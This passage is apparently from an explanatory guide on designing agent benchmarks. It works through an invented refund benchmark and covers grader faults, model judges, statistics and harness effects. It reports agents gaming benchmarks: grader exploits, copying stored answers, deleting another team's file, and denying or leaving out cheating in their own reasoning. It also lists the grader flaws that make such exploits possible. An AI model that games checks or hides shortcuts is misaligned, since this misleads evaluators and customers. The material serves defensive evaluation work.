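The tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, have similar problems. Of its 50 airline tasks, 24 were faulty, so Rabanser and colleagues tested their agents on only the other 26. Such faults also distort measured calibration. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time and always states a confidence of 90%. If the grader rejected all its work on the 24 faulty tasks, its measured success rate would be 47%, so it would look badly overconfident and its calibration score would fall from 1.00 to 0.57.

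Questions written by experts can be wrong too. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI's reported score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra is on this version. Wrong answers in the key can make a benchmark seem harder to saturate than it is, because models get no credit for solving those problems correctly.

Checking every question by hand is slow, so a team at Stanford University looked for statistical signs of faults. Their paper, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), starts from the idea that models with high overall scores should usually do better on each question. If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. Suppose five agents attempt two of the shop's requests:

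| Agent's score on the other requests (invented) | Request 12 | Request 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Fail | Pass |
| 70% | Fail | Pass |
| 80% | Pass | Pass |
| 90% | Pass | Fail |
| 95% | Pass | Fail |
| Correlation with overall score | 0.89 | −0.86 |

Someone should check request 41 first. The Stanford team applied several statistics of this kind to nine benchmarks and had experts review the flagged questions. In the best case, 84% of those questions were faulty.

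The method needs results from many models. With only five agents, if three passed a request at random, the results would look like those for request 41 one time in ten. The method also can't detect a wrong key that makes every agent fail, because strong and weak agents then score the same. And a sound question may stand out because it tests a separate skill. If the weaker agents happen to handle gift cards better, the gift-card requests would look suspicious, and deleting them would remove information the shop needs.

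### Checking the refund benchmark

The shop should first have two staff members independently work out the correct result for every request. They should see only what the agent will see, since anyone who remembers the original case may use information that isn't in the task. If each gets 5% of the requests wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about one request in 400. But a badly worded policy can mislead both in the same way, so matching answers don't prove that the result is correct.

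Solving a task reveals more faults than reading it. Reviewers rated the task descriptions and tests in SWE-bench Verified, but many faults became clear only after the tests rejected solutions written by much stronger models. Cognition's researchers solved a random selection of FrontierCode tasks themselves to check that the instructions were clear.

The next step is to test the grader with attempts whose correct verdict the shop already knows. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes two basic checks for the company's private coding benchmark: each task must pass with the real repair and fail without it. Lu and colleagues add two more. The person who wrote a task tries to pass it with deliberately incomplete work, and then writes a valid solution that differs from the official one. For refunds, the test attempts might include these:

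| Test attempt (invented) | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded correct result | Pass | The harness or grader is broken |
| No action at all | Fail | Refusals pass because the database should stay unchanged |
| A $40 refund in payments of $25 and $15 | Pass | The grader expects a single payment |
| The right amount, but for the wrong order | Fail | The grader checks only the amount |

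The second row is easy to overlook. If 30 of the 100 requests should be refused, an agent that crashes at the start would score 30. The shop can prevent this by requiring the agent to record a decision for every request.

Some builders use a language model to keep tests from being too strict. FrontierCode uses one to adjust its tests to the names and wording in each solution. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) has an agent write new tests for each solution, following experts' instructions. Both approaches can accept solutions that the builder didn't foresee, but the model may also adapt a test so far that incorrect work passes. Builders therefore need to run the adapted tests on deliberately wrong solutions too.

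Once the grader passes these checks, the shop can run a pilot with several strong agents and review every request that they fail or disagree on. If agents from three developers all reach the same result and it differs from the key, the key may well be wrong. Reviewers should see the competing results without knowing which is the key or which agent produced the others. The shop also has to review all the agents' failures, because correcting only the keys that hurt agent D would raise D's score without giving its rivals the same help.

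Some failures come from the harness. In the Northwestern study, a hidden background check made commands stall, so the model appeared to be struggling. Telling agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 points. The researchers also examined five existing benchmarks for agents that repair security bugs, and each had at least one of the nine faults on their list.

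The shop should also check a random sample of passes, because reviewing failures will not reveal incorrect work that the grader accepted. If all 30 passes in a sample are correct, up to about 10% of all passes could still be wrong. A clean sample of 100 would lower that limit to about 3%. Reviewers may also find agents that passed by taking a shortcut.

AI agents can do much of the first reading. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, they found most of the tasks the engineers considered broken but were less likely to notice weak tests. Engineers named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. People should therefore check some of the tasks that the agents consider sound.

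### Comparing a model judge with people

A program can compare order databases, but it can't easily check whether an agent gave a customer the true reason for a refusal. To score explanations as well, the shop would probably use a language model as the judge, and it would first have to compare the model's verdicts with people's.

Overall agreement is a poor test when most attempts are correct. Suppose two staff members review 200 explanations, settle their disagreements, and find 180 correct and 20 incorrect. A judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time:

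| 200 explanations (invented) | Judge that accepts everything | More careful judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct explanations accepted | 180 of 180 | 171 of 180 |
| Incorrect explanations rejected | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Agreement with people | 90% | 93.5% |
| Agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) | 0 | 0.68 |

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement between two graders with the agreement expected by chance, given the share of explanations each accepts. It shows that the first judge is useless. The shop should still publish the two error rates separately, because they have different effects. The careful judge rejects 5% of correct explanations and accepts 20% of incorrect ones.

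The second rate rests on four mistakes in 20 cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The shop can narrow this range by writing more explanations that are deliberately incorrect, including some that are fluent and polite but give the wrong reason. It can also borrow a check from FrontierCode, whose task writers each produce four solutions of different quality to see whether the grader scores them as intended.

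If the error rates are known, the earlier formula can be turned around to estimate the true success rate:

p = (measured score − a) / (1 − r − a)

The careful judge accepted 175 of the 200 explanations, or 87.5%. With r at 5% and a at 20%, the formula gives (0.875 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 90%, which matches the staff's verdicts. The correction works for a new agent only if the judge's error rates stay the same. An agent that writes more persuasive explanations might get more incorrect ones accepted, so staff should check a sample from each new agent. They should also repeat the check whenever the shop changes the judge's model or instructions.

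## Preventing scores earned without doing the task

Grading errors that favour agents tend to become more common, because training can teach agents to exploit them. Suppose a supplier trains its refund agent by reinforcement learning, letting it attempt thousands of practice requests and reinforcing whatever it did on the attempts that passed. If the grader passes some attempts that leave the customer without the right refund, the training reinforces those too. Researchers call the result reward hacking, and NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers have to design training tasks carefully to prevent it.

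A simple calculation shows how quickly a shortcut can take over. Say honest attempts pass 20% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and the agent starts by taking the shortcut in 1% of its attempts. If each round of training reproduces the mix of attempts that passed in the round before, the odds of a shortcut grow fivefold every round:

| Rounds of training (invented) | Attempts that use the shortcut |
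|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 86% |

Real training changes a model more gradually, but it still favors the shortcut as long as the shortcut passes more often than honest work. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, the odds of taking the shortcut would grow by only about 11% per round. Shortcuts therefore spread fastest on hard tasks, which builders choose to delay saturation.

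Agents can bring the habit of taking shortcuts to a benchmark they have never seen. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a shortcut, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained heavily by reinforcement learning, took one 13.9% of the time. The rates depended strongly on post-training, so shortcuts aren't inevitable. But benchmark builders don't control how suppliers train their agents, so they should assume that some agent will eventually find any flaw.

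### The Berkeley audit

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, audited eight well-known agent benchmarks with a program that did none of the tasks. The program scored 100% on five, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026).

A month later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reported on ten benchmarks. This time they got near-perfect scores on nine, including OSWorld. They found 219 flaws and sorted them into eight classes. The last column of this table counts the benchmarks in which each class was a major flaw (some benchmarks had two):

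| Class of flaw | Repair | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | Grade on a separate, clean machine after the agent has stopped | 4 |
| The grader trusts results that the agent can influence | Have the grader collect its own evidence | 4 |
| Answers are within the agent's reach | Store them where the agent has no access | 2 |
| The grader runs the agent's output as code | Treat the output as data in a fixed format | 2 |
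| Text matching is too loose | Compare exact values | 1 |
| The checks ignore part of the task, or its content | Check every condition for success | 1 |
| A model judge obeys text written by the agent | Mark that text as material to be judged, and test the judge on manipulative examples | 0 |
| The agent has more permissions than it needs | Allow only the tools and network access the task requires | 0 |

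Most flaws affected either a single task or every task. The first two classes were the most damaging because an agent could exploit them without knowing anything about a particular task. Excessive permissions rarely produce a score by themselves, but they can make another flaw easier to exploit. They also put other people at risk. Agents under evaluation reached real outside systems in 2026, and the notes to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cite Anthropic's report on three such incidents.

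The team then had a coding agent patch each benchmark. The patches stopped nearly all of the original attacks, but when the team searched again, only four benchmarks had become much safer. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable because their designs put the agent and the grader too close together, and no small code change could separate them. For the other four (AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena), three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of vulnerable tasks below 10%, and to zero for OSWorld and WebArena, meaning that one automated attacker found no more vulnerabilities. The attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code, so they may have missed the same vulnerabilities.

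None of this is evidence that developers got their published scores this way. Most of those scores were well below 100%, which is hard to explain if the agents had been using flaws that let them pass every task. The Berkeley program could also study the benchmark's code beforehand, while an agent in an ordinary run may see only its task. There are individual cases, however, such as IQuest-Coder-V1. Its developer claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' stored history. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%.

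For the refund benchmark, the harness should stop the agent at the end of each attempt, copy the order database to another machine and grade it there. The correct results should never leave that machine. The harness should take the record of payments from the simulated payment service rather than from a log that the agent writes. The shop also plans to publish its grader, which is safe if an agent can pass only by settling the request. Suppliers can then report flaws the shop has overlooked.

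Attempts also need to be isolated from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". If the shop's harness keeps notes or files from one attempt to the next, a single shortcut could spread through all eight runs of a request.

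### Tests before release

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help benchmark builders find such problems. It covers two kinds of validity. A task is valid if an agent needs the intended skill to complete it, and an outcome is valid if passing the grader means that the agent completed the task. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post about the checklist on the ddkang blog, gives an example of each kind of grading error. One benchmark marked correct actions as wrong because a website had changed since the builders wrote the check. Another, SWE-Lancer, didn't store its test files securely, which could let an agent pass without completing the task.

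The checklist's website, from UIUC Kang Lab, also recommends examining how an agent reached its result, measuring a model judge's accuracy reproducibly, and using frozen copies of websites. The team applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes. ddkang's *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that agents' success rates fell after two repairs to the benchmark.

A benchmark can score well on a checklist and still be easy to cheat, because many minor strengths can outweigh one fatal flaw in the overall score. The website rates SWE-bench Verified higher overall than WebArena (60.3 against 45.4), yet of the two, the Berkeley team could repair only WebArena. Wang and colleagues offer a more specialised list of 30 yes-or-no questions, which ends with attempts to cheat the finished benchmark.

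The cheapest of these attempts use agents with no ability at all. Suppose 40 of the shop's 100 requests call for a full refund, 10 for a partial refund, 30 for a refusal and 20 for a handover. With a grader that requires a recorded decision for every request, simple agents would score as follows:

| Agent (invented) | Average | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always refuses | 30% | 30% | 30% |
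| Always refunds the full price | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Picks a full refund, a refusal or a handover at random | 30% | 0.01% | 86.5% |

Requiring repeated success eliminates the random agent but not the agents that always do the same thing, because a shortcut that works once on a task works every time. Under pass@8, which counts a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, the random agent would appear better than most real ones. The shop can't get all of these scores down to zero without dropping its ordinary refunds and refusals, so it should publish those scores next to the real results. Readers can then see that an agent averaging 45% has barely beaten a rule that refunds everybody. Breaking the results down by type of request also shows that this rule fails every request that should be refused.

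These agents only find flaws that take no effort to exploit. To find the rest, the shop can use an automated search program like the Berkeley team's BenchJack. BenchJack first maps where the grader relies on something the agent controls, then looks for the eight classes of flaw. Because many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless, it finally tries to earn a high score without doing any task. The shop should run the program on a private copy of the benchmark before release and again after every change to the harness.

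Staff who check a sample of successful attempts for grading errors should also look for shortcuts. Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated. When asked, they admitted to cheating and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Their written reasoning was only partly useful, since some models wrote almost nothing about the step where they cheated. Thaman found an explicit justification in only 72% of shortcuts. Reviewers should therefore check what the agent did, using logs that it can't edit.

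Nobody can read every log of a large benchmark. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) examined unusually high scores and used a model to flag suspicious runs, many of which turned out to be innocent. False flags are to be expected when shortcuts are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 successful refund attempts used a shortcut, and the monitor catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the honest attempts. It flags 40 shortcuts and 95 honest attempts, so about 70% of its flags are false. A person should confirm each flag before it changes a score, and should also read some attempts that the monitor passed.

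*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids much of this work by planting shortcuts whose use a program can detect. The shop could leave a file of supposedly correct refunds on the agent's machine, with every amount wrong by an odd number of cents. An agent that pays one of those amounts has almost certainly used the file, and it fails the request because the amount is wrong. But the trap doesn't detect shortcuts the shop hasn't thought of.

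### How often agents take shortcuts

Two public trackers estimate how common this behaviour is. One of them, CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), covers ten categories of work, including mathematics, programming and research. Each task contains bait, such as a file with a finished answer, and the instructions don't expressly forbid using it.

Press reports of its results conflict. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) gave September rates from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. Adding Opus 5.5 explains the new lowest rate, but not the rate for Muse Spark 1.3. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* lists that model among those tested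 in September, when the lowest rate was 48.2%, so its rate has dropped by at least 9 points. CAIS may have changed the tasks, the scaffold or the way it counts attempts. The reports don't show which, so the two sets of figures don't belong in one ranking.

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its tracker on 1 December 2026. Its test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes. It counts tampering with the scorer, but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or oversteps a boundary. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using. The first four rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and the others from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between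 AI Models*:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated, average of 25 scenarios |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Opus 5.5 offers the clearest comparison, with 11% on CheatBench and 4.1% on Gray Swan's scenarios. OpenAI's gap is larger, at 48.2% against 0.8%, but those figures come from different versions of Astra. OpenAI may have trained the newer one to avoid shortcuts, or Gray Swan's scenarios may offer fewer of them.

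Cheating rates differ between such tests largely because of how the tests are designed. CheatBench puts bait in every task and makes the tasks hard enough that honest attempts often fail. In a protein-design task, after seven failures, Opus wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy another agent's designs, and then opened the file. Cheating rates also vary with the type of work. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game tasks and in 100% of knowledge-work scenarios such as writing reports.

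The instructions may matter even more. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs when given no warning, and in 8.5% when given a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure. Four models cheated more under stricter instructions, but that could be chance, since each model ran each task only once per condition. In AISI's tests, where the tasks had clear rules, the highest rate was 14.1%, for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's rates are lower bounds, since its reviewers may have missed some cases.

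People also disagree about what should count as cheating. An employee who finds a colleague's finished work in a shared folder would often be right to use it. CheatBench is meant to distinguish consulting a reference from knowingly bypassing the task, but without an explicit rule, two reasonable people could judge the same attempt differently. A high CheatBench rate shows that a model needs clear limits, but not how often it would break limits it had been given, which would be more useful for a shop with a written refund policy to know.

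### How to score a detected shortcut

Kouremetis's 22 models passed 41.5% of tasks on average without a warning, but only 26.1% once he removed the passes that involved cheating. The treatment of these attempts can change a result completely. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task it completes half the time. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold:

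| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR normally counts these attempts as failures, but it doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. Dropping the attempts isn't neutral, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

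Suppose a shop tests an agent on 100 refund requests, and the agent settles 70 properly, fails 10 and passes 20 by a shortcut. It scores 70% if the shortcuts count as failures, 90% if they count as successes and 87.5% if the shop drops them, since 70 of the remaining 80 passed. Dropping them assumes that the agent would have done as well on those 20 requests as on the others. If it took shortcuts because those requests were hard, 87.5% is too high.

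Counting shortcuts as failures is right when the score should predict what customers will experience, because a shortcut leaves them without a correct refund. But that score may be too low as a measure of ability. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, could probably have solved most of the SWE-bench Pro tasks for which it copied a fix. If the refund agent could settle 15 of the 20 requests honestly, its ability is 85%, but the shop can find that out only by closing the loophole and running those requests again. In a test of dangerous capabilities, where underestimating a model is the worse mistake, evaluators should publish the range of possible scores until they have rerun the tasks with the loophole closed.

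When an agent takes a shortcut that the shop's instructions didn't rule out, it is fairer to correct the instructions or the harness and rerun every agent on the affected requests than to fail the agent for the shop's oversight. If the agent broke a written rule, the attempt should count as a failure in every score. An otherwise perfect agent that takes a forbidden shortcut in 5% of its attempts would then average 95% but get a pass^8 of only 66%. The shop should publish the number of confirmed shortcuts next to the score, because a buyer may accept an agent that fails and hands the request back, but not one that makes an unpaid refund look paid.

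## How many tasks and runs a comparison needs, and what to report

Once the shop has decided how to count shortcuts, it might find that an agent settles 80 of its 100 requests. A different 100 requests from the same mail, or a second run of the same 100, could easily have given 76 or 84. The shop needs to know how much the score varies from each source before deciding how many requests to write and how often to run them.

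### Two sources of error

An agent has a different chance of success on each request. Let B be the variance of those chances between requests. Within one request, the results of repeated runs have a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success on it, and W is the average of this over all requests. With n requests and k runs of each:

standard error = √[(B + W / k) / n]

More runs shrink only the second term, while more requests shrink both. Suppose the agent averages 80%, with B = 0.06 and W = 0.10. (The two always add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 at this average.) For 100 requests:

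| Runs of each request (invented) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 72% to 88% |
| 2 | 3.3 points | 73% to 87% |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 74% to 86% |
| 10 | 2.6 points | 75% to 85% |
| Unlimited | 2.4 points | 75% to 85% |

Agents A and B are the two extremes. Agent A has the same chance of success on every request, so the variance between requests (B) is zero, and running each request five times cuts its standard error from 4.0 to 1.8 points. Agent B gets the same result each time a request is repeated, so the variance within requests (W) is zero, and its standard error stays at 4.0 points however often the shop repeats them.

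The shop can calculate the standard error without knowing B and W, by working out the agent's success rate on each request, taking the standard deviation of those 100 rates and dividing it by √100. The result includes both sources of variation. A common mistake is to treat five runs of 100 requests as 500 independent results, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points instead of the correct 2.8.

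The calculation assumes that the shop wants to know the agent's success rate on future mail. If it only wanted the rate on these 100 requests, B would drop out, and the error would be 3.2 points with one run and 1.4 with five. NIST's statistical report AI 800-3 calls the success rate on the wider set of possible tasks "generalized accuracy". It estimates this with generalised linear mixed models, a kind of regression that can also estimate how difficult each question is. NIST tested the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The simpler calculation is good enough for a shop with a handful of agents.

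### When to add tasks and when to add runs

For a fixed number of attempts, adding new requests always makes the average more precise than repeating old ones does. Running 500 different requests once each gives a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 2.8 for 100 requests run five times each.

But somebody has to write each request and check its correct result. If a request costs c to prepare and an attempt costs r, the most precise average for a given budget comes from this number of runs:

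k = √[(W / B) × (c / r)]

Suppose a request costs $20 to prepare and an attempt costs $0.60, roughly the price of a conversation in τ-bench. If the shop tests only one agent, k is about 7. If it expects to test ten agents on the same requests, preparation costs only $2 per agent, and k drops to about 2. If only the average matters, a builder who already has plenty of checked tasks should run each one once.

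A reliability benchmark still needs repeated runs. The shop could run every request eight times to estimate pass^8, then use any remaining budget for new requests, since more repeats would hardly improve the estimate of the average.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose agent F settles 80 of 100 requests and agent G settles 88, with one run each. If the shop treats these as two unrelated scores, the standard error of the 8-point gap is 5.2 points and the 95% interval runs from −2 to 18, so G might be no better than F.

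Both agents attempted the same requests, though, and a hard request is usually hard for both. The shop can remove this shared difficulty by comparing the agents request by request:

| One run of 100 requests (invented) | G succeeded | G failed |
|---|---|---|
| F succeeded | 78 | 2 |
| F failed | 10 | 10 |

The agents had the same result on 88 requests, which count as differences of zero. Of the other 12, G won 10 and F won 2. The standard error of the gap is now 3.4 points and its interval runs from 1 to 15 points, so G is probably better. With repeated runs, the shop would subtract F's success rate on each request from G's and calculate the standard error from those 100 differences.

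Pairing greatly reduces the number of requests a comparison needs. This table assumes that the weaker agent scores 80%, that each agent gets one run, that paired agents get different results on 12% of requests, and that the builder wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 95% level:

| True gap (invented) | Same requests for both agents | Different requests for each agent |
|---|---|---|
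| 10 points | about 90 | about 200 each |
| 5 points | about 370 | about 900 each |
| 3 points | about 1,040 | about 2,630 each |

A benchmark of 100 requests can't support a claim of a 3-point improvement from a single run. The builder should calculate how many requests the comparison needs before writing them, because afterwards there is little to do about a shortage except write more.

Leaderboards make many comparisons at once. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) tested 11 systems on 128 office tasks, which gives 55 pairs to compare. If all 11 had been equally good, about three pairs would still have looked different at the 95% level by luck. The paper groups systems that its data can't separate instead of ranking them from 1 to 11. Even so, two of the four boundaries between its performance labels disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons.

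### Related tasks

The formula also assumes that the requests are unrelated. Suppose the shop writes 20 requests and makes five versions of each by changing the names and prices. An agent that misunderstands one version will probably fail the other four, so the benchmark contains much less information than its 100 requests suggest. With m versions in a family and a correlation of ρ between their results, the standard error grows by this factor:

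√[1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

At m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 1.7, and the standard error for a single run rises from 4.0 to 6.9 points. The 100 requests then give about as much precision as 33 unrelated ones. To allow for this, the shop can average the results within each family and calculate the standard error from the 20 family averages. The same applies to several questions about one document, or to thousands of requests that a program generates from one template.

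### Scores near 100%

If an agent settles 100 of 100 requests, its results don't vary, so the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. At 98 of 100, the formula gives an interval from 95.3% to 100.7%, which includes rates above 100%. The Wilson interval avoids both problems by including only the true success rates consistent with the result. It runs from 93.0% to 99.4% for 98 successes and from 96.3% to 100% for 100 successes.

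For a claim such as "at least 99% reliable", the shop can work backwards. If the true success rate were only 99%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299. So about 300 attempts without a failure support a claim of 99% success with 95% confidence:

| Claimed success rate | Attempts needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
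| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If no attempts fail, the number needed is approximately three divided by the highest failure rate the claim allows. If one fails, the 99% claim needs 473 attempts, and the shop has to decide before the test whether to allow one failure. An evaluator who keeps adding attempts until the agent passes has more than a 5% chance of approving an agent that falls short.

Good agents can also fail this test. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% has a 22% chance of completing 299 attempts without a failure, and one at 99.9% has a 74% chance.

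These numbers hold only if the attempts are independent and come from the mix of work that the claim covers. Suppose an agent always fails one kind of request, which makes up 2% of the mail, and always settles the rest. Its true success rate is 98%, so it should not pass. A test of 300 different requests would almost certainly include one it fails. With ten requests run 30 times each, the agent has an 82% chance of a perfect record, because that is the chance that none of the ten is the kind it fails. The shop can run one request 300 times to show that the agent handles that request reliably, but a claim about all its mail requires about 300 different requests.

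### How scaffolds and providers move scores

None of these intervals allows for a change in how the system runs, which can matter more than everything above. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* goes through the steps between a model and its published score. Here are some of the differences it reports, with the provider figures as The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reads them from Epoch AI's chart:

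| What changed | Model and benchmark | Scores or difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond | 74% to 80% |
| Scaffold | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | up to 11 points |
| Scaffold | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | up to 15 points |
| Software interface to the model | A MiniMax model on τ-bench | 23 points, according to MiniMax |
| Provider | GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond | below 40% to about 80% |

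The effect in the first row may be due to chance alone. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 3 points, and Epoch AI saw a similar spread when it changed nothing between runs. The scaffold effects are much larger, and Bjarnason and colleagues found an even larger one, a drop of nearly 29 points when they ran Devstral-2 in a different scaffold.

The last row covers companies that run the same downloadable model on their own servers and sell access to it. Some of them cut answers off early, returned empty ones, or refused requests when Epoch AI sent too many. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked it wrong, which it doesn't normally do for published scores. Much of the spread therefore reflects poor service rather than a less capable copy of the model. These problems were more common with newer models, which evaluators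 are in the greatest hurry to test.

Stenstrom and colleagues had a similar experience when the same model scored 26.12 with one provider and 62.25 with another. Each score comes from one run, but a 36-point gap is too large to be luck. They found that the first provider rejected requests with more than four images, although some tasks needed 13. The second cut off responses at 32,768 tokens, despite advertising a limit eight times as high. They now check that a provider can handle the benchmark's most demanding requests before they score anything. The shop could do the same by sending its longest customer message and largest order record first.

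An agent's score also depends on whether service failures count in the denominator. Suppose an agent settles 80 of 100 requests, gets 12 wrong and never answers the other 8 because the connection times out. Its score is 80% if the timeouts count as failures and 87% if they are left out. The lower figure is right for a deployed service, because a customer who gets no answer doesn't care whose fault it is. Someone comparing models might reasonably retry the eight requests on a working connection. The choice can change the order of a leaderboard, as it did when Stenstrom and colleagues recalculated their results without the failed responses.

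Missing tasks cause the same difficulty. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. Epoch AI runs 484. A model that solves 334 of 477 tasks scores 70.0%, but it could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500. That range is wide enough to hide the difference between two leading models.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends marking every system's answers in the same way. Prompts and settings should also be the same if the evaluation tests their effect, but they can differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. Evaluators who adjust prompts along the way should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

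The shop should fix the scaffold, provider, prompts, time limit and token limit before the scored runs begin, and try any changes on its practice requests. Otherwise it will tune the scaffold to the test. It should also rerun old agents after changing the scaffold. Epoch AI made major improvements to its SWE-bench Verified scaffold in February 2026, so a higher score in March than in January could have come from the scaffold alone.

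### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra on the games of ARC-AGI-3. In the Standard harness, the model must select which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (approximate cost) | Provider Adapter harness (approximate cost) |
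|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. The harness mattered more than the effort setting, because Astra scored higher with OpenAI's context management and no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize gives no error bars, so the 1.3-point difference between high and maximum effort in the last column may be due to chance.

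The argument for reporting 62.7% is that every developer's model is tested through the same minimal interface, so a developer can't raise the score by building better software around the model. ARC Prize considers this the consistent way to compare developers, and believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

OpenAI had already argued for the other number in July, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark's public games. At the time, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the model's output to a sixth. OpenAI trains its models to work with these features and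 includes them in ChatGPT and Codex, so a score without them doesn't show how the models perform in those products.

Both arguments are sound, but they support different claims. An identical interface disadvantages some models more than others, since a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning. When each model runs in its developer's own software, nobody can tell how much of a lead comes from the model. Scores from developers' own software are more useful to a customer choosing between finished products. A company that plans to put a model into its own scaffold would learn more from scores on an identical interface, or from testing the model in that scaffold.

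Comparing one model's score on the first harness with another's on the second supports neither claim. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits it made the same comparison in its launch coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

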